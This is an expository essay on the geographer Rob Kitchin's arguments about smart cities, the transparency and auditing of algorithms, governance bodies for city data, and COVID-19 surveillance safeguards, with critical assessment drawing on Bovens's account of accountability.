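# Rob Kitchin on holding algorithms and data systems accountable

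## Who Rob Kitchin is and why he objects to technocratic government by data

Rob Kitchin is a geographer at Maynooth University in Ireland who studies how software and data change the way people run cities and live in them. According to Data School's *Rob Kitchin*, he has written or edited 37 academic books, alone or with others, and more than 200 articles and chapters. Much of this work is about algorithms and the councils, police forces and companies that act on their results. An algorithm is a set of defined steps that turns instructions or data into an output.

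*Code/Space* (2011), which he wrote with the geographer Martin Dodge, is about places that depend on software and stop working as intended when it fails. In *The real-time city*, Kitchin (2013) gives the example of a supermarket whose tills crash, so that customers cannot pay and the shop becomes in effect a warehouse. *The Data Revolution* (2014, second edition 2022) moves from software to data, especially big data, which are collected in or near real time, in fine detail, and with the aim of covering everyone rather than a sample.

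From 2013 to 2018 he led the Programmable City, a project on how digital systems were changing the management of cities. His current project, Data Stories, runs from 2022 to 2027 and examines the planning and property data that Irish housing policy relies on, according to the Housing Agency's *Rob Kitchin* (2024). The European Research Council funded both projects, with a grant of €2.4 million for Data Stories, according to Maynooth University. The project's plan is to chart Dublin's planning and property databases first, then work with twelve organisations, four each from the state, business and civic society. Kitchin, who also writes crime novels, has turned his fieldwork into a book of 208 fictional stories, each exactly 100 words long, which Data Stories offers as a free download.

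### Smart cities and accountability

A smart city uses networked digital technology and large data flows to run services and make decisions. Some people use the term for a city whose economy depends on innovation and skilled workers, but Kitchin mostly writes about sensors and software. Dublin's traffic control room is an ordinary example. Kitchin told Joan Fitzgerald, who edits a book series on cities, that it takes in data from 800 detector loops under the roads, 380 cameras, pedestrian crossing buttons and bus transponders. In such systems, software and staff use the data to change the timing of traffic lights.

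The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, say a city's transport department that uses such a system, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anybody, but they can expose a failing that parliament then acts on. If there is no possibility of consequences, Bovens considers the actor to be providing only non-committal information.

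The definition is Bovens's, not Kitchin's. It is still useful for judging Kitchin's proposals, because one can ask of each who must give an explanation, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is bad.

Data systems can break this relationship at its first step by letting officials avoid explaining their decisions. Kitchin quotes the designer Usman Haque on how a city manager can defend a decision that comes under attack: "It's not me, it's the data!" This defence works only if the data are neutral and the calculation settles the matter, and Kitchin denies both.

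### The argument against technocracy

Technocratic governance treats political questions as technical ones for experts and systems to settle. In *The ethics of smart cities and urban science*, Kitchin (2016) argues against it by discussing urban science, which uses computers to model and simulate how cities work.

His example is the operations centre in Rio de Janeiro, a partnership between the city government and IBM. As he described it, 400 professionals worked there with live data from 30 agencies, covering traffic, utilities, emergency services and weather, along with social media and whatever the public sent in by phone, internet and radio. Analysts monitored the data and built predictive models for daily management and for disasters such as floods. A police officer at an accident could look up how many ambulances were on the way. But in *Making sense of smart cities* (2014), Kitchin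 complains that nearly every paper on the subject mentions Rio although it is exceptional, since most cities are fitting digital systems into what they already have. The centre is better evidence of what smart city advocates hope for than of what a typical council does.

Kitchin's argument starts with the people who decide where to put a sensor, what it should measure and how to sort the readings, within limits set by budgets and privacy law. He calls data "always already cooked", a phrase he takes from other scholars. Big data also tend to record what is easy to capture, such as taps, swipes and movements, and an analyst can learn much less from them about why people did these things. A Rio resident who never contacted the city and lived on a street without cameras would have left little trace on the centre's screens.

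This is the safest part of the case, but it proves only that city data are partial. People also design thermometers and choose where to hang them, and thermometers still measure temperature. Critics have to show case by case whether city data mislead, and Kitchin himself writes that such data are useful for understanding and managing cities.

Kitchin then turns to the people who build the models. He attributes to urban science a realist epistemology, the view that the city exists independently of any observer and that careful measurement reveals it as it really is. He calls this the "God's eye" view and replies that nobody has one, because every model represents the city from a particular point of view. His argument is weaker here, because the position he describes combines two beliefs that can be held separately. A modeller can think that traffic exists whether or not anyone counts it and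 still admit that the count misses cyclists.

Kitchin's survey of the field suggests that many modellers are in roughly this position. The boldest claim he quotes, that correlation makes theory unnecessary, comes from a 2008 article in *Wired* by Chris Anderson. Urban scientists, by Kitchin's account, tend to prefer a more cautious method, mining data for hypotheses and then testing them in the usual way. The urban modeller Michael Batty largely supported the concerns that Kitchin and two colleagues raised about city dashboards (websites that display a city's indicators), as Kitchin, Lauriault and McArdle (2015) acknowledge in *Urban indicators and dashboards*. The charge fits the sales talk better than it fits working scientists, but it still matters because the official who buys the system may have heard only the sales talk.

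Kitchin's objection rests mainly on a claim about values. Cities, he writes, are full of competing interests and "wicked problems", which people cannot define without taking sides. For example, an algorithm that sets traffic lights might minimise total delay, but an engineer must first decide whose delay to count, and no amount of traffic data can settle that choice. If the algorithm counts vehicles, a bus carrying fifty people gets the same weight as a car carrying one. If it counts people, the bus gets fifty times the weight, and the lights should often change in its favour. Including pedestrians changes the answer again.

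Kitchin takes the traffic example further in *Reframing, Reimagining and Remaking Smart Cities* (2018), arguing that technical schemes against congestion usually smooth or reroute the flow without addressing the excess of vehicles on the roads. A defender of modelling could fairly answer that having to write down an objective brings the choice into the open when somebody publishes the objective and a council debates it, which is the sort of politics Kitchin wants.

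Kitchin concludes that models should not override deliberation and experience. He uses the Greek words *phronesis* for knowledge that people gain from practice and deliberation and *metis* for knowledge that comes from experience, and models tend to push both aside. A planner who has sat through years of public meetings about a junction has phronesis, and a bus driver who knows which corner floods has metis. In a 2015 interview with New Geographies, Kitchin said he would prefer big data to complement these kinds of knowledge rather than replace them.

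This conclusion follows if the point about values holds, even if urban scientists are less naive than Kitchin makes out. He wants cities to use models and other knowledge together, but that is no guide when the two disagree. Experience can also mislead. Kitchin reports the advocates' argument that real-time evidence can replace anecdote, intuition and clientelist politics (government by favours). Residents of a city with a corrupt planning department might have good reason to trust the model over the planner.

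### Do finer data answer him?

From the 1970s on, critics said that earlier city models were reductionist, collapsing varied people and complicated social relations into data points and universal laws. Kitchin sets out urban scientists' reply that today's data are so varied, complete, detailed and easy to link that an analyst can take account of context.

This is a good reply to the objection about averages. A record of every tap-in and tap-out on the London Underground hides far fewer differences between people than a travel survey of a handful of them. Finer data also fill some of the gaps left by selective measurement, but someone still chooses what to record, and even the most detailed data omit people who don't carry the right card or phone. More detail doesn't give the modeller a neutral standpoint either, though only the cruder advocates ever claimed one. Nor does it resolve the conflict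 of values. Even with perfect data on who waits in buses and cars and for how long, someone would still have to decide whose wait matters more.

The remedy also threatens privacy, because detail about context is mostly detail about people. Kitchin cites an estimate that 8,300 cameras across the UK were capturing 30 million number plates a day. He also cites Renew, a company whose sensors on 200 London bins picked up identifiers from more than four million devices in one week of 2014. Hardly anyone walking past a bin can give or refuse consent to this collection.

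### Solutionism

Solutionism is the belief that technology can solve social problems once people frame them as technical problems. Kitchin takes the word from the writer Evgeny Morozov, who explains it in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). Morozov borrowed it from architecture and urban planning.

Kitchin uses the word more narrowly than Morozov does. In *The real-time city* he mainly objects that technical fixes are shallow, because they help a city manage the symptoms of deep problems more efficiently but leave the causes in place. Morozov says explicitly that he means more than a poor fit between technological fixes and wicked problems. He thinks solutionists often try to fix things that are not problems, and that inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity can be "virtues in disguise". On his view, a technology could work perfectly and still do harm by removing something worth keeping.

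Rio's mayor, Eduardo Paes, said the operations centre was meant to knock down the "silos" between departments. Morozov asks whether the silos were doing any good, whereas a critic who found the fix merely shallow would ask what else the city should do. Kitchin supplies an answer to Morozov's question. He observes that separate surveillance systems, run by agencies that share information badly or not at all, have so far kept anyone from seeing everything about a citizen, and that centres like Rio's push towards a single all-seeing vantage point. This is a clear case of an inefficiency that protects people, though Kitchin does not credit Morozov with the idea. By 2018 he had also moved closer to Morozov in general terms, objecting that many smart city projects begin with a technology and find a purpose for it afterwards.

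### What he asks for

Kitchin ends the 2016 paper by calling for three changes. People who run cities should stop treating them as machines they can control and see them as open, contested and unpredictable, which means using models alongside other knowledge. Urban scientists should drop the claim to neutrality and acknowledge the limits and politics of their work. And everyone involved should deal with the ethics much more thoroughly. He says that researchers owe their fellow citizens a duty of care beyond what the law and review boards require, that professional bodies should revise their standards, and that city managers should protect residents' privacy through their contracts with suppliers.

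He asks scientists to change less than his preceding argument suggests. He says the basic methods of analysis, modelling and simulation need not change radically, but researchers should describe how the methods work in messy practice and tone down their claims. A modeller could comply with one frank page on limitations. By Bovens's test, that page would be an explanation without a forum, because nobody in particular has to question it and nothing happens if it is poor. The contracts look more promising, since a city that signs one can demand answers from the supplier and act on a breach. In 2018 Kitchin extended the list to six, adding the goals of smart cities, the way officials govern with the technology, and working relations among companies, officials, researchers and residents.

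Kitchin does not want cities to switch the systems off. He writes that intelligent transport systems improve traffic flow and phone apps provide useful services, so critics should not "throw the baby out with the bath water". He helped build public dashboards for Dublin and Cork, and says he would not have done so if he thought that kind of knowledge worthless.

Kitchin is often impatient with other critics. In Fitzgerald's *Interview with Rob Kitchin*, he says engineers and city staff were ignoring academic work on smart cities, mainly because the critics "weren't offering any policy or practical suggestions". He had made a similar complaint in *Making sense of smart cities*, where he said that critical scholars seldom did applied work and seemed to base much of their criticism on company and government documents instead of interviewing people. The exceptions he named included Adam Greenfield,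 Anthony Townsend and Dan Hill, who had all worked on urban technology projects.

Kitchin's own response was to get involved. He built the Dublin Dashboard with the city council, pressed for citizens to get all the data and tools on it that the council had, and was talking to Intel and Microsoft about possible projects. He admits the risk of "going native" and says that most of the officials and companies he met were open to criticism, though this is his impression of people who agreed to work with him. In the New Geographies interview, he had also described how the smart city industry adopts the language of citizen participation while surveillance and privatisation continue. A critic who works from the inside can end up supplying some of that language.

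## Transparency and auditing: what examining an algorithm can show

Nobody can hold a council or a company to account for an algorithm without knowing something about how it works. In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, Kitchin (2014) asks how an outsider could find out. He wrote it as a working paper for the Programmable City project, and the journal version appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2017. Kitchin argues that reading the code is not enough, because the algorithm is only one part of what he calls a socio-technical assemblage, which also includes the data, people, institutions, laws, money and ideas that shape the algorithm and its use.

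### Counting ghost estates

Kitchin describes programming as two translations. The programmer first turns a task into a set of rules, then turns the rules into code. Occasionally the rules already exist, as with Pythagoras's theorem for finding the third side of a right-angled triangle, but usually someone has to make them up. His example is a count of Ireland's "ghost estates", the housing developments left empty or unfinished after the 2008 crash.

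Even with a database showing which properties in the country are occupied and which are finished, a researcher must decide how many houses make an estate and what share of them must be empty or unfinished for it to count as a ghost estate. Kitchin defines a ghost estate as one with 10 or more houses, over 50% of them vacant or under construction. The five invented estates below show how much the classification depends on those two numbers.

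| Invented estate | Empty or unfinished / total | Share | Kitchin's rule | Minimum cut to 5 houses | Threshold cut to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 / 12 | 58% | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 9 / 9 | 100% | no | yes | no |
| C | 18 / 40 | 45% | no | no | yes |
| D | 11 / 20 | 55% | yes | yes | yes |
| E | 4 / 6 | 67% | no | yes | no |
| **Ghost estates** | | | **2** | **4** | **3** |

Kitchin's rule excludes estate B, where nobody lives, because it is one house too small. It also excludes estate C, which has the most empty houses of the five. Published code would let anyone find the 10-house and 50% thresholds and rerun the count with different ones, but it wouldn't explain why either threshold is right. That justification has to come from the purpose of the count. An official worried about families living without street lights has good reason to include estate E, while an economist measuring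 oversupply may not care about six houses.

The second translation also involves choices, though it looks more mechanical. Kitchin's later account, *Ghost Estates* (2019), gives the threshold as 50% rather than "over 50%". An estate of ten houses with five empty passes one version of the rule and fails the other, though the two versions differ by only a single character in the code.

Kitchin took the example from his own work. Kitchin and two colleagues (2012) describe how their team searched a commercial address database that the Irish postal service and the state mapping agency had built. They first looked for estates that had been under construction for at least two years and were at least 25% unoccupied or unfinished. After seeing a draft map, they raised the threshold to 30%, visited some of the estates to check the results, and published the map on a blog in January 2010. The count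 that Kitchin later reported, 620 estates at the end of 2009, is based on a 50% threshold. Someone reading the final code would see only one of these thresholds.

The number mattered because the state was then planning to spend an estimated €54 billion on property loans, and public debate about empty estates relied largely on anecdote. A government survey in May 2010 found 2,846 "unfinished estates". It counted estates of two or more homes and applied a 10% vacancy threshold to recently completed ones. The two counts also differ in date and method, so the definition doesn't explain the whole gap. The Irish Times' *Where are our ghost estates* gives a clearer example of how a definition affects a count. The official total fell from 2,876 in 2011 to 1,770 in the next survey, mainly because the department had stopped counting vacancy and counted only outstanding building work. Anyone who saw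 only the totals might have thought that builders had finished more than a thousand estates.

### Four obstacles

The ghost estates program was small, and Kitchin's own team wrote it. For larger systems, he describes four obstacles, which the journal version regroups as three.

Closed access makes algorithms hard to examine. Companies guard their code because it gives them an advantage over competitors and because users who understood it could game it. State agencies also write code in private. Open-source projects are easier to study, but the systems researchers most want to see are usually proprietary.

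Even a researcher with access to a system may struggle to understand it, because programmers combine hundreds of algorithms, take some from shared libraries and leave others only partly documented. In Kitchin's example of a credit rating agency, someone with access might learn the formula for sorting people, but not necessarily the reasons for the choices behind it, and probably no single programmer at the agency understands the whole system.

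The third obstacle is that algorithms constantly change. Google or Facebook may run dozens of versions of an algorithm at once to compare them, so a user may get a different version five seconds later. A test therefore shows only how one version behaved at one time.

Algorithms can have unexpected effects that vary with the setting. Kitchin cites Mahnke and Uprichard, who typed the same terms into Google's autocomplete from two locations and got different suggestions. He concludes that one test proves little about other cases, and that researchers need to repeat experiments under different conditions or compare several cases.

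Kitchin acknowledges that much of this comes from other people. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that companies hide rules which affect people's life chances, so nobody can contest them. The anthropologist Nick Seaver described algorithmic systems as having "hundreds of hands reaching into them". Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism, supplied the account of reverse engineering that Kitchin uses and warned that the method gives only glimpses. Kitchin's own contribution is mostly to organize these points, set them beside a list of methods, and insist on studying the whole assemblage.

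Nick Montfort and colleagues, who wrote a book about a one-line computer program, hold that "the working of code is knowable". Seaver doubts that this helps much with a large system, and Kitchin agrees with him. Even if Seaver is right, the obstacles to fully understanding a system may matter less for accountability than for scholarship, because resolving a complaint often requires much less than full understanding. If a credit agency has confused a woman with a stranger who has the same name, she needs to see her record and have someone correct it, and knowing the history of the code would not help her.

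### Six methods and what each one misses

Kitchin's first method is to read the code. A researcher can trace the rules, follow them through successive versions, or write the same program in several languages and compare the results, as Montfort's group did. This is the best way to find a threshold such as the 50% one. But old code is often what programmers call a "Big Ball of Mud", which even its writers struggle to follow. The researcher needs to know both programming and the subject, such as credit or housing, and will still learn little about how people use the program.

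A researcher can also write an algorithm and record the decisions made along the way. Malte Ziewitz did this with a program for generating random walks through a city, and found that the task kept changing as he tried to define it. The account of the ghost estates map is useful in the same way, because it includes the discarded 25%. But people are poor judges of their own work, and may work differently when they know they will write about it. The method also leaves out most of the algorithms that most need scrutiny, since those are usually written by other people.

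Researchers use reverse engineering to study a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal rules they cannot. They feed in chosen data and study what comes out. *The Wall Street Journal*, for instance, sent invented customer profiles to shopping sites to see whether prices changed. Tests like this can show that a factor such as location affects the output, but seldom exactly how much weight it has. Companies also try to detect and block the automated accounts that would make the testing more systematic.

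The first three methods only let researchers guess what the designers wanted, so Kitchin's fourth is to interview developers or watch them at work. Scott Rosenberg spent three years following one company's attempt to build a new product, with access to its meetings and chat rooms. Yuri Takhteyev joined an open-source project in Rio de Janeiro and wrote code for it. Kitchin thinks both learned a great deal about how people make software, but notes that neither analyzed the particular algorithms.

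The fifth method is to study the whole assemblage, using company documents, tenders, laws, trade fairs and the careers of the main people involved. Kitchin borrows the researcher Stuart Geiger's comparison that studying an algorithm alone is like studying a law without the courts, the police or the debate that led to it. This method is the most likely to reveal why a council bought a system. It also takes the most work, and Kitchin recommends a team rather than a lone researcher.

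The last method is to study a system's effects by observing and interviewing the people who use it or live with it. They may use it in ways its designers never planned, as people did with phone and web applications after the earthquake in Haiti. Kitchin lists no drawback to this method, but a serious one is that it can't always identify what caused an effect. If ambulances reach one district late, the cause may be the dispatch software, traffic or a shortage of crews, and watching the delays won't show which.

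Kitchin recommends combining the methods. In the ambulance case, for example, someone suspicious of the software could then test it with invented calls. He offers all six as research methods, though, and together they are not a regulatory audit scheme. An audit examines a system against stated criteria. Kitchin proposes no criteria for passing or failing and no right to enter a company, and he doesn't discuss what should follow from a bad result. In Bovens's terms, the methods can help a forum ask better questions, but they don't create the forum or any consequences.

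Kitchin's later remarks on audits are brief. Asian Scientist's *Keeping Smart City Algorithms Accountable* (2020) paraphrases him as expecting audits of city AI to become commonplace in the near future. The paraphrase includes no plan for who would carry them out. Kitchin (2025) defines 413 terms in *Critical Data Studies*, and only "data audit" has "audit" in its heading. The entry describes an inventory of the data an organisation holds. An outsider can compile one for a property consultancy, for example, by going through its market reports and website. This is useful groundwork, but it can't establish whether the consultancy treats anyone fairly.

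The gap may not mean much, since Furman (2026) recommends in a review that the book be read as a guide to an emerging area rather than a definitive account. Kitchin demands more in the entry on accountability than in the 2014 paper. He writes in the entry that accountability works only if the law requires it, someone enforces it, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

### Transparency, proof and audits

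Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt transparency more than Kitchin does. In *Seeing without knowing* they describe ten limits of the ideal, and object to the common assumption that someone who can see a system can also understand and govern it. Kitchin responds to a closed or confusing system by adding more ways to study it. Ananny and Crawford's objection would apply even if all six methods succeeded, because a researcher could understand a system completely and still have no power over it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) also treats algorithms as socio-technical assemblages, and concludes that nobody can hold them accountable without a critical audience. Publishing the ghost estates code would have achieved little if no one in Ireland had been willing and able to argue about the 50%.

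Public pressure can also create consequences. *The Algorithms Beat*, in the *Data Journalism Handbook*, presents reporting on algorithms as a way to mobilise this pressure, alongside regulation and audits. This fits Bovens's point that consequences can be informal, though the pressure depends on readers caring about the story.

Jameson (2024), in *Accountability and Transparency in Urban AI*, argues that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Amsterdam and Helsinki, for example, publish registers of the algorithms they use, but she points out that good documentation does not explain who judged a system good enough for its purpose, or why. She also argues that a city is genuinely accountable only if it can stop using AI altogether, a stricter condition than any in Kitchin's paper on algorithms.

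Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), dispute that transparency is necessary. They propose using cryptography to check a system without publishing its code. An agency would first issue a digital fingerprint of its rule, so that it could not later change the rule without detection. It could then supply a mathematical proof that a given result came from that rule, while keeping the rule and the personal data secret.

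In the case of the ghost estates, this method could prove that the team had used the same threshold for every estate without exposing a database that it held under licence. It eases two of the obstacles Kitchin describes, since it works on closed systems and establishes which version was in use on a given day. But the agency has to build it in from the start. A proof that everyone faced the same rule also does not show that the rule was good, since the proof would be just as valid with a threshold of 90%.

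Audits can address that question if their criteria cover it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) focus on third-party audits and draw on fields such as finance, where outside audits have a longer history. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make algorithms accountable, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits. Someone has to choose the auditors, get them access and act on what they find, and Kitchin's methods leave these matters open.

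Auditors, like scholars, have trouble getting access to the systems they study. When outsiders audited Proctorio, software that monitors students during remote exams, they tested OpenCV, the open-source software it is built on. Such a test may be good evidence of a flaw in OpenCV, but it can't rule out that the company has since fixed the flaw in its own product or added another.

### Models that learn from data

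Kitchin's two translations assume that somebody writes the rule. In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs match them. If inspectors visited 500 Irish estates and labeled each one a ghost estate or not, a model trained on those labels might sort new estates well. But nobody would have chosen a 50% threshold, and anyone who opened the model's file would find thousands of numbers and no threshold.

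People still make these choices, but at a different stage. Someone decided which estates to visit and told the inspectors what to look for. Someone also decided whether it is worse to miss a ghost estate or to label a finished estate as one. For such a model, the first translation turns a task into a set of examples and a measure of error, and a good audit would start there.

Kitchin partly anticipated this. The 2014 paper mentions the choice and quality of training data, and code that rewrites itself as it learns. In *Critical Data Studies*, Kitchin warns that poor training data can produce significant bias and error, and notes a complaint in his field that studies of automation concentrate on algorithms and neglect data. He still defines an algorithm as a set of defined steps. That definition fits the training procedure, but it isn't much help in explaining why the finished model rejected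 an application.

Some of Kitchin's methods hold up better than others. Reading the code reveals much less than before. In interviews, developers can explain their aims but not a rule they don't know themselves. Reverse engineering remains more useful, because a tester with access can change an estate from nine houses to ten and see whether the answer changes, although no one can try every combination. Studying the assemblage becomes more important because the labels come from there, and studying effects works much as it did before.

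### Outside access in 2025 and 2026

Companies can refuse a researcher more easily than a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has surveyed methods for auditing online platforms and considered how new powers could let regulators examine more than independent auditors can. The EU's Digital Services Act grants some powers of this kind. It makes the largest platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to apply for platforms' internal data to study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the Act requires.

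Some AI companies have instead agreed to outside testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its evaluators give a model tasks and study what it does, which is close to Kitchin's third method, though he does not make the comparison himself. Because the company cooperates, the evaluators don't have to pose as ordinary users, but they can work this way only as long as the company agrees.

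Neither arrangement covers most of the systems Kitchin writes about. The Digital Services Act applies to online services, not to a council's traffic lights, and a council that buys software may have the right to inspect it only as far as the contract allows. Some cities have begun to write inspection rights into their contracts. Jameson describes a coalition led by San José in California, whose model agreement binds suppliers to requirements on performance, bias and human oversight.

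## Rules and public bodies for governing city data

A council with inspection rights in its contract can question a supplier, but the people whose data the system collects are not party to that contract. Privacy rules have traditionally protected them through notice and consent, which requires an organisation to tell people what data it collects about them and get their agreement. Kitchin (2016) argues in *Getting smarter about smart cities*, a report for the Irish government, that in a smart city this has become "an empty exercise or is absent".

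### Why consent is not enough

Drivers can't refuse to be recorded by number-plate cameras, and pedestrians couldn't refuse to be detected by the sensors on London's bins. A sign may notify people, but they can opt out only by avoiding the area, which Kitchin calls unreasonable and unrealistic.

Even when people are asked for consent, it does little to protect their privacy. Kitchin quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who says that people don't read privacy policies, don't understand the ones they read, often know too little to choose well, and can make poor choices even when they are informed. They also can't negotiate, since refusing the terms means losing the service. Regulators tend to check whether the company followed the correct consent procedure, rather than whether anyone really consented.

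The rules cover inferences even less. If a man's phone shows that he often goes to gay bars, a company may guess that he is gay and send adverts to the home he shares with his family. The technology researcher Kate Crawford and the law professor Jason Schultz pointed out that the privacy rules of the time didn't oblige the company to tell him or ask him, because it never collected data on his sexuality. Other people's disclosures can also reveal his sexuality. Kitchin cites a calculation that knowing the sexual orientation of 20% of social media users is enough to infer everyone else's with high accuracy.

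It is also hard to know whom to complain to. A bus app may involve its developer, an app store, a phone network and the public agency that supplies the bus times, and any of them may pass data on. The journalist Julia Angwin counted 212 firms trading in personal data in the United States in 2014. Only 92 let people opt out, and 65 of those demanded more data first.

This argument is weaker against European law, which already let public bodies process data for a public task without consent. But if individuals aren't checking what the city does, someone else has to. Consent is one of the fair information practice principles, a widely adopted set that also covers limited collection, stated purpose, access and accountability. Kitchin wants to update these principles and have public bodies apply them.

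### Automation and due process

Kitchin distinguishes three levels of automation, drawing partly on a Human Rights Watch report about weapons. With a human in the loop, the system finds a match but waits for a person's command, as when an officer checks a facial recognition result. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself but an operator can override it, as in a traffic control room. With the human out of the loop, it acts alone, for example by spotting an unpaid congestion charge and issuing the fine.

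Kitchin is mainly concerned with fully automatic systems, and here he relies on the American legal scholar Danielle Citron's idea of "technological due process". Due process normally means that the state must tell people the case against them and let them answer it. Citron observed that programmers routinely change a rule when they turn it into code, usually by accident and without authority to do so.

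Suppose a bylaw gives drivers until midnight the next day to pay a charge, but a programmer codes the deadline as 24 hours after entry. A woman who drives in at 8 a.m. on Monday and pays at noon on Tuesday has obeyed the bylaw, but the system fines her. No councillor voted for the 24-hour rule, and she can't find it because the code is secret. People on American no-fly lists are worse off, because nobody tells them why they are listed and they can't contest the listing.

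Having a person review automated decisions doesn't guarantee due process. An officer who approves every match within two seconds adds very little. An automatic fine may be fair if it comes with a clear explanation and a proper appeal, because the driver's ability to learn the rule and get somebody to cancel the fine matters more than whether a person approved it.

### Four kinds of remedy

According to The Programmable City, the Irish prime minister's department commissioned Kitchin's 2016 report, which was the first publication of the Government Data Forum. The forum is an advisory panel drawn from industry, civil society, universities and the state. Kitchin proposes market, technical, policy and governance remedies. He says existing legal tools are not fit for purpose, but leaves new laws to the EU and national governments.

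The market remedy relies on companies protecting privacy for fear of losing customers. Kitchin thinks this can help but doubts it is enough, because some firms have almost no competitors and others are careless or deliberately abusive. If companies sell privacy as a premium feature, poorer people may go without it. His figures on security also suggest that the incentive is weak. In a 2014 survey of American executives, a breach cost firms an average of $201 for each lost record, yet 27% of firms had no plan for dealing with one. The incentive is weaker still for street cameras, because the supplier sells to the city, not to passers-by.

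Technical remedies include encryption, access controls and prompt security updates. Tools for individuals, such as ad blockers, don't protect people from cameras. The policy remedies are revising information principles, training officials, companies and the public, and designing systems to be private and secure by default.

Kitchin proposes four bodies to govern city data. A smart city advisory board, with members from government, business and community groups, would meet two or three times a year to set strategy and ethical principles. An oversight committee would meet four to six times a year to audit the work and certify assessments of each system. A core privacy and security team would carry out those assessments, test equipment instead of trusting the vendor, and train staff. A computer emergency response team would deal with hacks, although Kitchin thought a national centre might do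 this for Ireland's small cities.

Kitchin found few working examples. Seattle had set up a privacy advisory committee after criticism of the city's data practices. The city's technology department led the committee, whose members included police, librarians, academics and industry leaders. It planned annual staff training and privacy impact assessments that anyone could read online. Kitchin thought other cities could learn from it, but admitted that its published principles mostly confirmed existing legal duties. Critics wanted wider membership, a chief privacy officer and dedicated staff.

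Kitchin's model for communicating with the public was Transport for London. It used short, plain policies to tell passengers what data it held, why, who received them and how long it kept them, from 24 hours to seven years. This is good notice, but it gives passengers no way to refuse being filmed on a bus with cameras.

### Nine questions for a number-plate camera

The core team's ethics and security assessment would cover nine matters. The table applies them to an invented council that wants to use cameras to charge drivers for entering the city centre.

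| What the assessment covers | What the council would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Data generated | Plate, time and place only, or also a photograph showing the driver? |
| Processing and derived data | Can staff use repeated sightings to work out someone's routine? |
| Ownership and access | Does the council or the camera company own the records? |
| Links to other datasets | When may staff look up the owner's address? |
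| Possible reuse | May police search the records for suspects? |
| Sharing with third parties | What does a debt collector receive? |
| Publication | Hourly traffic counts, or something more detailed? |
| Storage and security | How soon does the council delete the record of a driver who has paid? |
| Breaches and hacks | Who tells drivers, and how quickly? |

The question about reuse is especially useful, because a council could otherwise build a tracking system while thinking it was only collecting a charge. The safest answer to several of these questions is not to keep the data. Dublin's traffic control room did not save its camera footage, according to The Sunday Business Post's *The human side of smart cities* (2017).

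But all nine are about handling data, and none covers whether the council needs cameras, how often they misread a plate, or how a driver can appeal against a mistake. The core team would also carry out a privacy impact assessment, which might raise some of these questions.

### The city as a buyer

Kitchin argues that because residents can't negotiate with vendors, the city has to do it for them. The answers to the nine questions would influence which bid wins. Vendors would have to provide full privacy and security documentation, and their contracts should require prompt updates and help with incidents at any hour.

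A city has the most leverage before it signs a contract, while several companies are still competing for it, and much less if it later finds it can't move its data to another system. In 2017 Kitchin told The Sunday Business Post that cities "got bamboozled at the start" but were now taking more control and setting conditions on data use.

The arrangement depends on the city government wanting what its residents want. If the police hope to search the number-plate records, the council may have little interest in a contract that forbids it.

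### Who can impose consequences?

The core team answers to the oversight committee, which is the forum in Bovens's terms. Kitchin would give the committee three or four outside experts and a small group of city officials, including the head of the core team. The head would then help to audit their own work, alongside colleagues who may have bought the systems. There is good reason to include officials, who know the systems and can change them, but they could attend and answer questions without a vote.

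The committee could refuse to certify a system, but Kitchin doesn't say that an uncertified system must be switched off. If a system already in use falls short, the city draws up a "roadmap" for complying later. Penalties would have to come from elsewhere, such as a court or the data protection regulator. Without penalties, a city could use the committee for ethics-washing, a show of ethical concern meant to avoid regulation.

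Members of the public could report security bugs to the core team, but none of the four bodies would hear an appeal from the woman with the mistaken fine. Kitchin takes up the problem of missing due process from Citron but leaves it to existing courts and regulators. The Government Data Forum could only advise, so the report didn't oblige any Irish city to set up these bodies.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a comparable duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using most of the AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk, a public body must set out how it will use the system, whom this may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify a national authority. The assessment covers harm and complaints, which Kitchin's nine questions leave out, and the notification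 involves a body outside the city.

However, his assessment would apply to far more systems. The duty doesn't cover AI safety components in road traffic management, and a camera that only reads number plates probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The duty also hasn't taken effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

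### Surveillance during COVID-19

In *Civil liberties or public health, or civil liberties and public health?*, Kitchin (2020) dealt with a harder case, because governments were introducing contact-tracing apps and electronic quarantine checks within weeks. He wrote the paper in April 2020, before anyone had systematically evaluated these measures.

Kitchin first asks whether the technology works, which the 2016 assessment doesn't cover. Phone location data are typically accurate to between 5 and 20 metres, which is too imprecise to judge a distance of two metres. Bluetooth can't detect a wall between two people. The planned British app would count only contacts of 15 minutes or more, so it would miss someone sneezing in a supermarket aisle.

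Kitchin argued that such systems would be effective only with mass testing, few cases, a firm legal basis, and enough participation. For tracing apps, he put the required participation at 60% of the population, a figure that came from developers. In Singapore, only 17% had installed the voluntary app after a month. The 60% condition turned out to be too strict. Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales had prevented hundreds of thousands of cases by the end of 2020, although only about 28% of people used it regularly.

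His safeguards have held up better. He credits them to campaigners and regulators, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the European Data Protection Board. There are nine:

- The data collection must rest on science and need.
- The technology must be open about its aims and workings.
- It must have an end date.
- Its designers must build in privacy.
- People should ideally choose to take part.
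- The developers must publish the source code and an impact assessment.
- Nobody may share the data outside the project, reuse them or sell them.
- Nobody may try to identify anonymous people.
- There must be oversight, a legal basis and a way to challenge misuse.

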